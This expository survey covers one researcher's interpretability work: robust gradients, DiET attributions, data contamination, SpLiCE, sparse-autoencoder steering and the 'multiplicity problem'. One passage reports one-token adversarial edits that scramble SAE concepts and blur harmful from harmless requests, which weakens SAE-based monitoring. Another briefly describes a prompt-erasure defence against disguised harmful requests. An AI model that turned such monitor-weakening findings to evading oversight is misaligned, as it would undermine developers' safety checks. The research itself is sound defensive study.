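In their first theorem, they prove that, for very small noise, this property is equivalent to having a gradient that points along the manifold. Suppose an image has two pixels, and realistic images differ only in the first. If the gradient is (3, 1), its squared length is 3² + 1² = 10. The second pixel contributes 1 of this, so 10% points off the manifold. Random noise of variance σ² in both pixels produces an average squared change in the output of 10σ². Noise in the second pixel alone produces σ², which is also 10%. If training reduces the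 gradient's second component to 0.1, both shares fall to about 0.1%. For larger noise, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

But the grass behind a dog can also change in realistic ways, so pointing along the manifold isn't enough to pick out the dog. The researchers therefore split each image into the *signal*, kept as small as possible, and the *distractor*, the pixels that carry no information about the label. Grass is part of the distractor if dogs and cats appear on it equally often, but it becomes part of the signal if dogs appear on it more often, because it then helps to predict the label. So the signal depends on the dataset and may include more than the object a person would point to.

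Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal predictor, an ideal classifier that knows exactly how probable each label is for each image. Its gradient is zero on the distractor. For the label "dog", the gradient of the log probability is

∇ log p(dog | x) = ∇ log p(x | dog) − Σ<sub>j</sub> p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j),

where j runs over the classes. A grass pixel has the same value of ∇ log p(x | j) for every class, say 4. If the classifier is 90% sure of "dog", the result is 4 − (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4) = 0. For a pixel on the face, with values of 4 for dogs and −1 for cats, the result is 4 − (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.5. This is the same cancellation that removes a shared shift from the gradient of the loss.

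Real networks aren't Bayes-optimal, and robust training usually discourages sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the effect of this training is still uneven. A network needs some sensitivity to realistic changes to predict labels, so reducing that sensitivity eventually makes it less accurate. Sensitivity to static doesn't help prediction, so training can remove it with little loss of accuracy. They present this argument as plausible but don't prove it.

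To test it, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with different types and strengths of robust training and ten random starts for each setting. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate 128 realistic directions of change around each image, out of 3,072 possible. They then added noise either along those directions or at right angles to them. To measure how readable the ResNets' gradients were, they compared them with those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using a similarity measure designed to match human judgements. The results, plotted as curves, show three stages.

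| Robust training | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Resemblance to the generator's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Intermediate ("Bayes-aligned") | Low | Roughly unchanged | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls again |

The pattern held across the types of robust training. Resemblance also rose with robustness on ImageNet, and the later decline appeared on a small-image version of ImageNet too.

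These results are good evidence about the data manifold but weaker evidence about the signal, because a diffusion model describes the background as well as the dog. A more direct test used images containing a handwritten digit and the letter "A", which appeared in every image and so didn't help the network classify them. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. That supports the theory, but only on a very simple dataset. The researchers also used gradients of the logits, and shifting all the logits by the same input-dependent amount can in principle make those gradients arbitrary.

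Some tasks also lack this split. In plain MNIST, the whole digit is signal and the background is blank. With a large set of very different classes, almost any background may help predict the label. In such tasks, even an ideal classifier's gradient would have nothing to leave out.

Later researchers have used the theory, but its scope is uncertain. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on it to justify using robust networks to find realistic changes to an image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in each model's "perceptual manifold", and finds that even the most robust models match only slightly better than chance. This suggests that robust networks are still far from capturing the overall structure of natural images, though it doesn't contradict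 the theorems, which concern gradients at individual images.

### Attributions with a known answer

The signal also provides a correct answer to check attributions against, which they usually lack. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) defines the ideal explanation as the smallest set of pixels that keeps the network's output almost the same when all the other pixels are replaced. In an ordinary network, covering an irrelevant patch of sky with a flat colour may still change the output, as the black patches did in earlier tests.

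Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), adapts the network so that covering irrelevant pixels no longer confuses it. It starts with a copy of the trained network and a mask for each image that keeps every pixel. It then repeats two steps:

1. Shrink each mask as far as possible while keeping the copy's output on the masked image close to its output on the full one.
2. Retrain the copy to give the same output on masked and full images, and to match the original network's output on full images.

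The masks keep fewer pixels each round, a schedule the researchers borrowed from pruning. They also proved that such a network's smallest masks recover the signal exactly if the network is Bayes-optimal and the signal contains no redundant information.

So that the correct explanation would be known, they added a barely visible patch of noise to every "normal" image in a set of chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia. The original network learned to rely entirely on the patch, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images. A correct explanation should therefore highlight only the patch. In a second dataset, Hard MNIST, each image had a large digit on a coloured background among smaller digits and noise, and a correct explanation should highlight the large digit.

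For each image, they took the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the correct answer contained. They then divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Chest X-rays | Hard MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.821 | 0.461 |
| FullGrad | 0.528 | 0.389 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.295 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.045 | 0.252 |
| Input gradient | 0.017 | 0.117 |

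A score of 0.821 means finding about 90% of the patch, while 0.461 means finding about 63% of the digit. DiET's lead over FullGrad is large on the X-rays and modest on the digits. On Hard MNIST, a B-cos network, a type designed to be interpretable, scored 0.465, about the same as DiET.

DiET highlighted grey hair, but also wrinkles and bow ties, in photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour. The researchers hadn't planted these clues, and nobody knew in advance all the clues the network used, but a network could plausibly pick these up from the data.

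The adapted networks gave the same label as the originals on 99.5% to 100% of images. But agreeing on labels doesn't guarantee that two networks use the same features, as the work on duplicate neurons and shifted logits had shown. Bhalla and colleagues also tested networks deliberately trained to have misleading gradients. On the X-rays, FullGrad's score fell to 0.004, while DiET's fell only to 0.631. That is impressive if people will use the adapted network, but if they keep using the original, the explanation describes a close substitute for it.

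### The price of robustness

All of this requires retraining the model. DiET needs full access to the network and its training data, and an outside auditor often has neither. In one test on digits, though, 1,500 unlabelled images were nearly enough. Adversarial training is also slow. When Srinivas and colleagues compared it with their low-curvature networks, each of its passes through the data took about five times as long as in ordinary training. Too much robustness lowers accuracy and makes the gradients less readable again, so developers have to find the right amount. Even a correct attribution shows only which features matter, not how the network uses them.

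### Two projects on language models

Outside attribution, Srinivas also worked at this time on data contamination, where benchmark questions leak into a language model's training data and may inflate its score. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models from scratch with benchmark questions inserted up to 144 times, and compared the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on 10,000 unseen ones. They also inserted benchmark questions four times each partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of the gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. The study covers only exact copies of questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Bordt and Pawelczyk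 spread the repeats throughout the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four repeats raised accuracy by about 1 point, but 144 still raised it by 19. Some recent models have clearly retained benchmark problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in a coding benchmark and their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

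The other project, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), describes a defence that erases parts of a prompt and checks what remains. This gives a mathematical guarantee against certain attempts to disguise harmful requests, but it is slow to run.

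## Concepts inside models, and the argument for foundations first

Researchers study a network's representation, the numbers it computes internally from an input, to find out whether it has anything like a concept of a face. Srinivas took part in three such studies in 2024 and 2025. The findings were fairly optimistic in the first and less so in the other two. He has since argued that a network's internals are an unreliable basis for explanations unless training shapes them for that purpose.

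### Describing an image in words

CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers, and its training pulls the list for a picture towards the list for its caption. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, used this to rewrite an image's representation as a weighted sum of a few words. Their vocabulary holds the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after some filtering. SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

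‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights),

where z is the image's representation, each column of C is the representation of one word, and no weight can be negative. The first term keeps the sum close to the original, and the second keeps the list of words short. Suppose the words "dog", "grass" and "frisbee" point in directions at right angles to each other, and an image contains 0.9 of "dog", 0.42 of "grass" and 0.12 of "frisbee". With λ = 0.25, the best weights are each 0.25 lower, stopping at zero, so they are 0.65, 0.17 and 0. The representations of real words overlap, so a computer has to solve for all the weights together. Most images end up with between 5 and 20 words.

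SpLiCE revealed a bias in CIFAR-100, a popular dataset, without any labels for clothing. When the researchers added up the words for whole classes, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

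It is less clear how much of CLIP's representation the words capture. Representations rebuilt from the words kept much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, but they were often no closer to the originals than ones rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to "noise" that has nothing to do with meaning. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The method also assumes that concepts add up inside CLIP. To check this, they placed two images on one canvas and tried to write the combined representation as a weighted sum of the separate ones. On ImageNet the weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the cosine similarity was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. That leaves roughly 42% of the combined representation's squared length unexplained.

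### Steering and disturbing concepts in language models

SpLiCE uses a fixed list of words. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts it with a method that learns its concepts from data, as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also do. An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites a representation as a few active components, and researchers hope each component stands for one concept. People or language models then label each component, usually by looking at the texts that activate it.

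If a component labelled "coffee" stands for coffee, strengthening it should make a language model write about coffee. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) applied this test to SAEs, probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect one concept. The logit lens translates a representation directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, and the tuned lens adds a trained step to this. For each method, the researchers strengthened one feature, converted the result back into the model's internal representation, and let the model continue an open-ended prompt. They used ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, with 210 prompts and four models of up to 8 billion parameters.

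None of the methods did as well as asking the model to write about the topic. The two lenses came closest, with success rates of about 50% and 60% while the text stayed nearly as coherent as usual. SAEs needed larger changes to have a reasonable effect, and Bhalla and colleagues mainly blame the labels given to SAE components. For example, one component labelled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans.

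The test favors the lenses because it counts a success when the topic word appears, and each lens feature is a word. The researchers couldn't use the logit lens to make a model answer in French. On his publications page, Srinivas takes the results as a reason to question the faithfulness of methods such as SAEs. That goes a little further than the experiment supports, because a feature could correctly record what the model has read without controlling what it writes next. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAE features tend to reflect the earlier text.

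In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed the text instead and measured how many of the most active concepts stayed the same. They replaced or added a single token (a word or part of one), using gradients to search for the most disruptive choice. In Gemma2-9B, only about 20% to 30% of the concepts stayed the same. One-token changes also nearly doubled the overlap between harmful requests and unrelated harmless ones, which matters if a developer plans to use SAE concepts to monitor a model. Even an ordinary synonym left only 66% to 73% of the concepts in place across five combinations of model and SAE. However, no synonym switched on or off any of the individual concepts the researchers were tracking.

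These results would matter less if the attacks had changed the language model's own representation just as much, so Li and colleagues trained probes on that representation to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The researchers also read the model's summaries of the altered texts, which rarely mentioned the new token.

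This is good evidence that the broad topic survived, but not that everything else in the representation did. A new word should change some concepts. The framework assumes that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, which is false for a word like "not". The synonym test largely avoids this problem, and its results are much milder. Li and colleagues warn against reading their findings as "a verdict against SAEs", and suggest using the attacks to filter out unstable concepts.

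### The multiplicity problem

Srinivas gives a more general reason for such failures in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*. The essay followed a guest lecture on feature attribution in Lesia Semenova's course at Rutgers University. Semenova lists the lecture for 9 March 2026 in *Interpretable and Explainable AI*.

Training adjusts a network to improve its outputs, but people interpret the network through its gradients and internal features. Srinivas calls the resulting problem multiplicity, meaning that different internals can produce the same behaviour but can lead to different interpretations. For example, the functions x and x + sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but their gradients there are 1 and about 7.3. The arbitrary logit gradients from the doctoral work are a more practical example.

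Two networks can have different features even when they give the same output for every input. Suppose a layer in one network holds two numbers, a for "dog" and b for "grass", and the next layer outputs 2a. A second network could hold a + b and a − b, and output their sum, which is also 2a. If a is 3 and b is 1, the first network holds (3, 1), the second holds (4, 2), and both output 6. Neither number in the second network represents "dog" by itself.

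Srinivas discusses two reasons why real networks may not be so arbitrary. One is a privileged basis, meaning that something in a network's design encourages concepts to line up with individual numbers. For example, a ReLU treats each number separately, so mixing the numbers before it and unmixing them afterwards generally changes the output. This effect is weaker in the residual stream, the running total to which a language model's layers add their results, because no ReLU acts on the total. SAEs are often applied to this total.

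The other is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts are linear functions of a network's features. If that is right, simple mixing does little harm. In the example, halving the sum of the second network's numbers gives *a* back, so a probe would still find "dog". Hiding it from a probe would take more complicated scrambling.

Srinivas calls both ideas important but considers them "accidental structure", which nobody should rely on because training doesn't guarantee it. SpLiCE relied on this kind of structure in CLIP and found a real bias. The essay shows that a model's internals could be arbitrary, but not that ordinary training makes them so.

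Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, which depends on the internals being orderly enough to understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track towards a kind of precise MRI scan for AI models. These researchers can also reply that a network's internals are facts about that network, whatever another network might do. Two calculators may multiply by different methods, but a correct account of one is still correct. On this view, multiplicity is a problem when someone draws a conclusion about behaviour from the internals without testing it.

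In the comments, a reader made a different objection, that the trouble comes less from models that agree at infinitely many points than from models that "agree nearly everywhere of interest". LIME and gradients examine unrealistic inputs, where a model's behaviour can change without anyone noticing. Someone who used only whole numbers could treat x and x + sin(2πx) as interchangeable, and the gradients would differ only because the functions behave differently between whole numbers. This suggests a narrower remedy for gradients, close to the off-manifold robustness that Srinivas had studied at Harvard. The remedy doesn't help with features, because the two dog-and-grass networks agree on both realistic and unrealistic inputs.

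Srinivas wants interpretability to be "feasible by design", through smoothness constraints or choices of architecture. Robust training had already made gradients more readable, but Srinivas leaves open which constraints would work for features. A constraint would have to act on the network's internal numbers, for example by penalising a layer when many of them are active at once. Making the network's output smoother can't be enough, because two networks that compute the same function are equally smooth even if their internal numbers differ. In a footnote, Srinivas welcomes the first efforts to train language models so that their written reasoning stays easy to monitor.

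### From pitfalls to missing foundations

In early 2023, Srinivas was still presenting unreliable explanations mainly as a technical problem with a technical remedy. The abstract in MERL's *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023), for a March seminar at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, moves from the no-free-lunch theorem to the implicit model of the data and then proposes low-curvature training. But that November, according to his CV, he gave a talk in Hyderabad titled "On the Missing Conceptual Foundations of Interpretable Machine Learning".

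The abstract of *On The (Missing) Foundations of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a similar talk for the University of Copenhagen's DeLTA Lab, describes three obstacles. Researchers struggle to define interpretability formally. They have no correct answers to measure progress against. They also find it hard to tell faithful explanations from plausible ones, which convince people that a model is right whether or not they reflect what it does.

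Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues extended the argument to the whole field in their 2026 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that explainability research has largely reversed the natural order by producing methods before it had clear goals or ways to test them. They want the field to prioritize four challenges, though they don't ask for a pause in new methods.

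First, researchers have no agreed definition of a feature attribution or a concept, and many methods have settings with no clear meaning, such as the neighbourhood in LIME or the number of active components in an SAE. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to counterfactual explanations as a better example, since these have the precise goal of finding the smallest change to an input that would change the prediction.

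An explanation must also have the right properties for its purpose. Faithfulness to the model is usually necessary, but common tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Faithfulness is also not sufficient. An explanation that tells a loan applicant to be ten years younger may describe the model correctly, but the applicant can't act on it.

The researchers want to evaluate explanations by having people use them in real tasks, such as finding a model's mistakes. Automatic scores could replace these human tests, but only after someone has shown that they predict success at the task. SpLiCE's user study found that people preferred its explanations to those of earlier concept-based methods. That is weak evidence by this standard, because users liking an explanation isn't enough.

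The last challenge is actionability. Many methods display information about a model without specifying who should act on it or what they can change. A doctor using a model, for example, usually can't retrain it as a developer can. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the poor steering results for SAEs as an example of the gap between seeing something in a model and being able to fix it.

They direct this criticism at methods presented as useful to somebody, and exempt research on model internals done mainly for scientific understanding. Srinivas's essay makes no such exemption, and multiplicity would be as much of a problem for a scientist as for an auditor.

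### The evidence from two surveys

For the first survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from six recent editions of three leading machine learning conferences. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 true-or-false questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability.

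These figures describe the papers' claims, not their quality. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If Gemini wrongly answered "true" about 12% of the time, it would report about 12% even if no paper had a definition or a user study. The survey therefore supports the claim that such papers are rare, but not a precise figure. By Gemini's count, about half the papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations, the position paper's main target. The survey also leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. It doesn't compare these papers with other areas of machine learning, so it can't show that 77% is unusually high.

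The second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations.

| Response | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
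| Had difficulty fitting explanations into their workflow | 38.2% |
| Found explanations significantly helpful | 44.1% |
| Found explanations moderately helpful | 32.4% |

About three quarters, or 26 people, found explanations at least moderately helpful, while 15 didn't know how to check their quality, so at least seven people gave both answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues see this as unrealised potential, since people already benefit from explanations without good ways to use them. But if people can't tell whether an explanation is right, their view that it helped is weaker evidence. The researchers acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier work found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

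The sample is also small, and 70.6% of respondents came from universities. Even a random sample of 34 would give the 44.1% figure a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are in industry.

Only three of the 34 (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal. Regulation is also a small part of Srinivas's public work. The position paper mentions regulatory auditing as a use where robustness should take priority. In March 2024, Srinivas gave a talk at Tufts University called "Introduction to Machine Learning and Contestability". Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues note that contestability, the ability to challenge an automated decision, requires meaningful explanations but that explanations alone are not enough.

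### Arguments for continuing with methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to their position. One is that the field is too young for foundations. On this view, if many current methods are broken, building theory around them would waste effort, and researchers might do better to try new ones. They reply that foundations include clear goals and tests, which would apply to future methods too, as well as theorems about existing methods.

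The authors argue that good principles could prevent years of work on dead ends, so they consider it shortsighted to object that new methods bring useful results sooner than theory does. They give no example from explainability of a definition that led to better methods, so their argument is largely a prediction.

The third objection is that deep learning succeeded by trial and error, with theory following later. The authors reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because accuracy kept rising on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability has no comparable measure. That difference is real, but it is a better argument for good tests than for formal definitions. Image recognition advanced without a formal definition of seeing, because researchers had ImageNet. The appendix lists an equivalent of ImageNet for explainability among the field's open problems.
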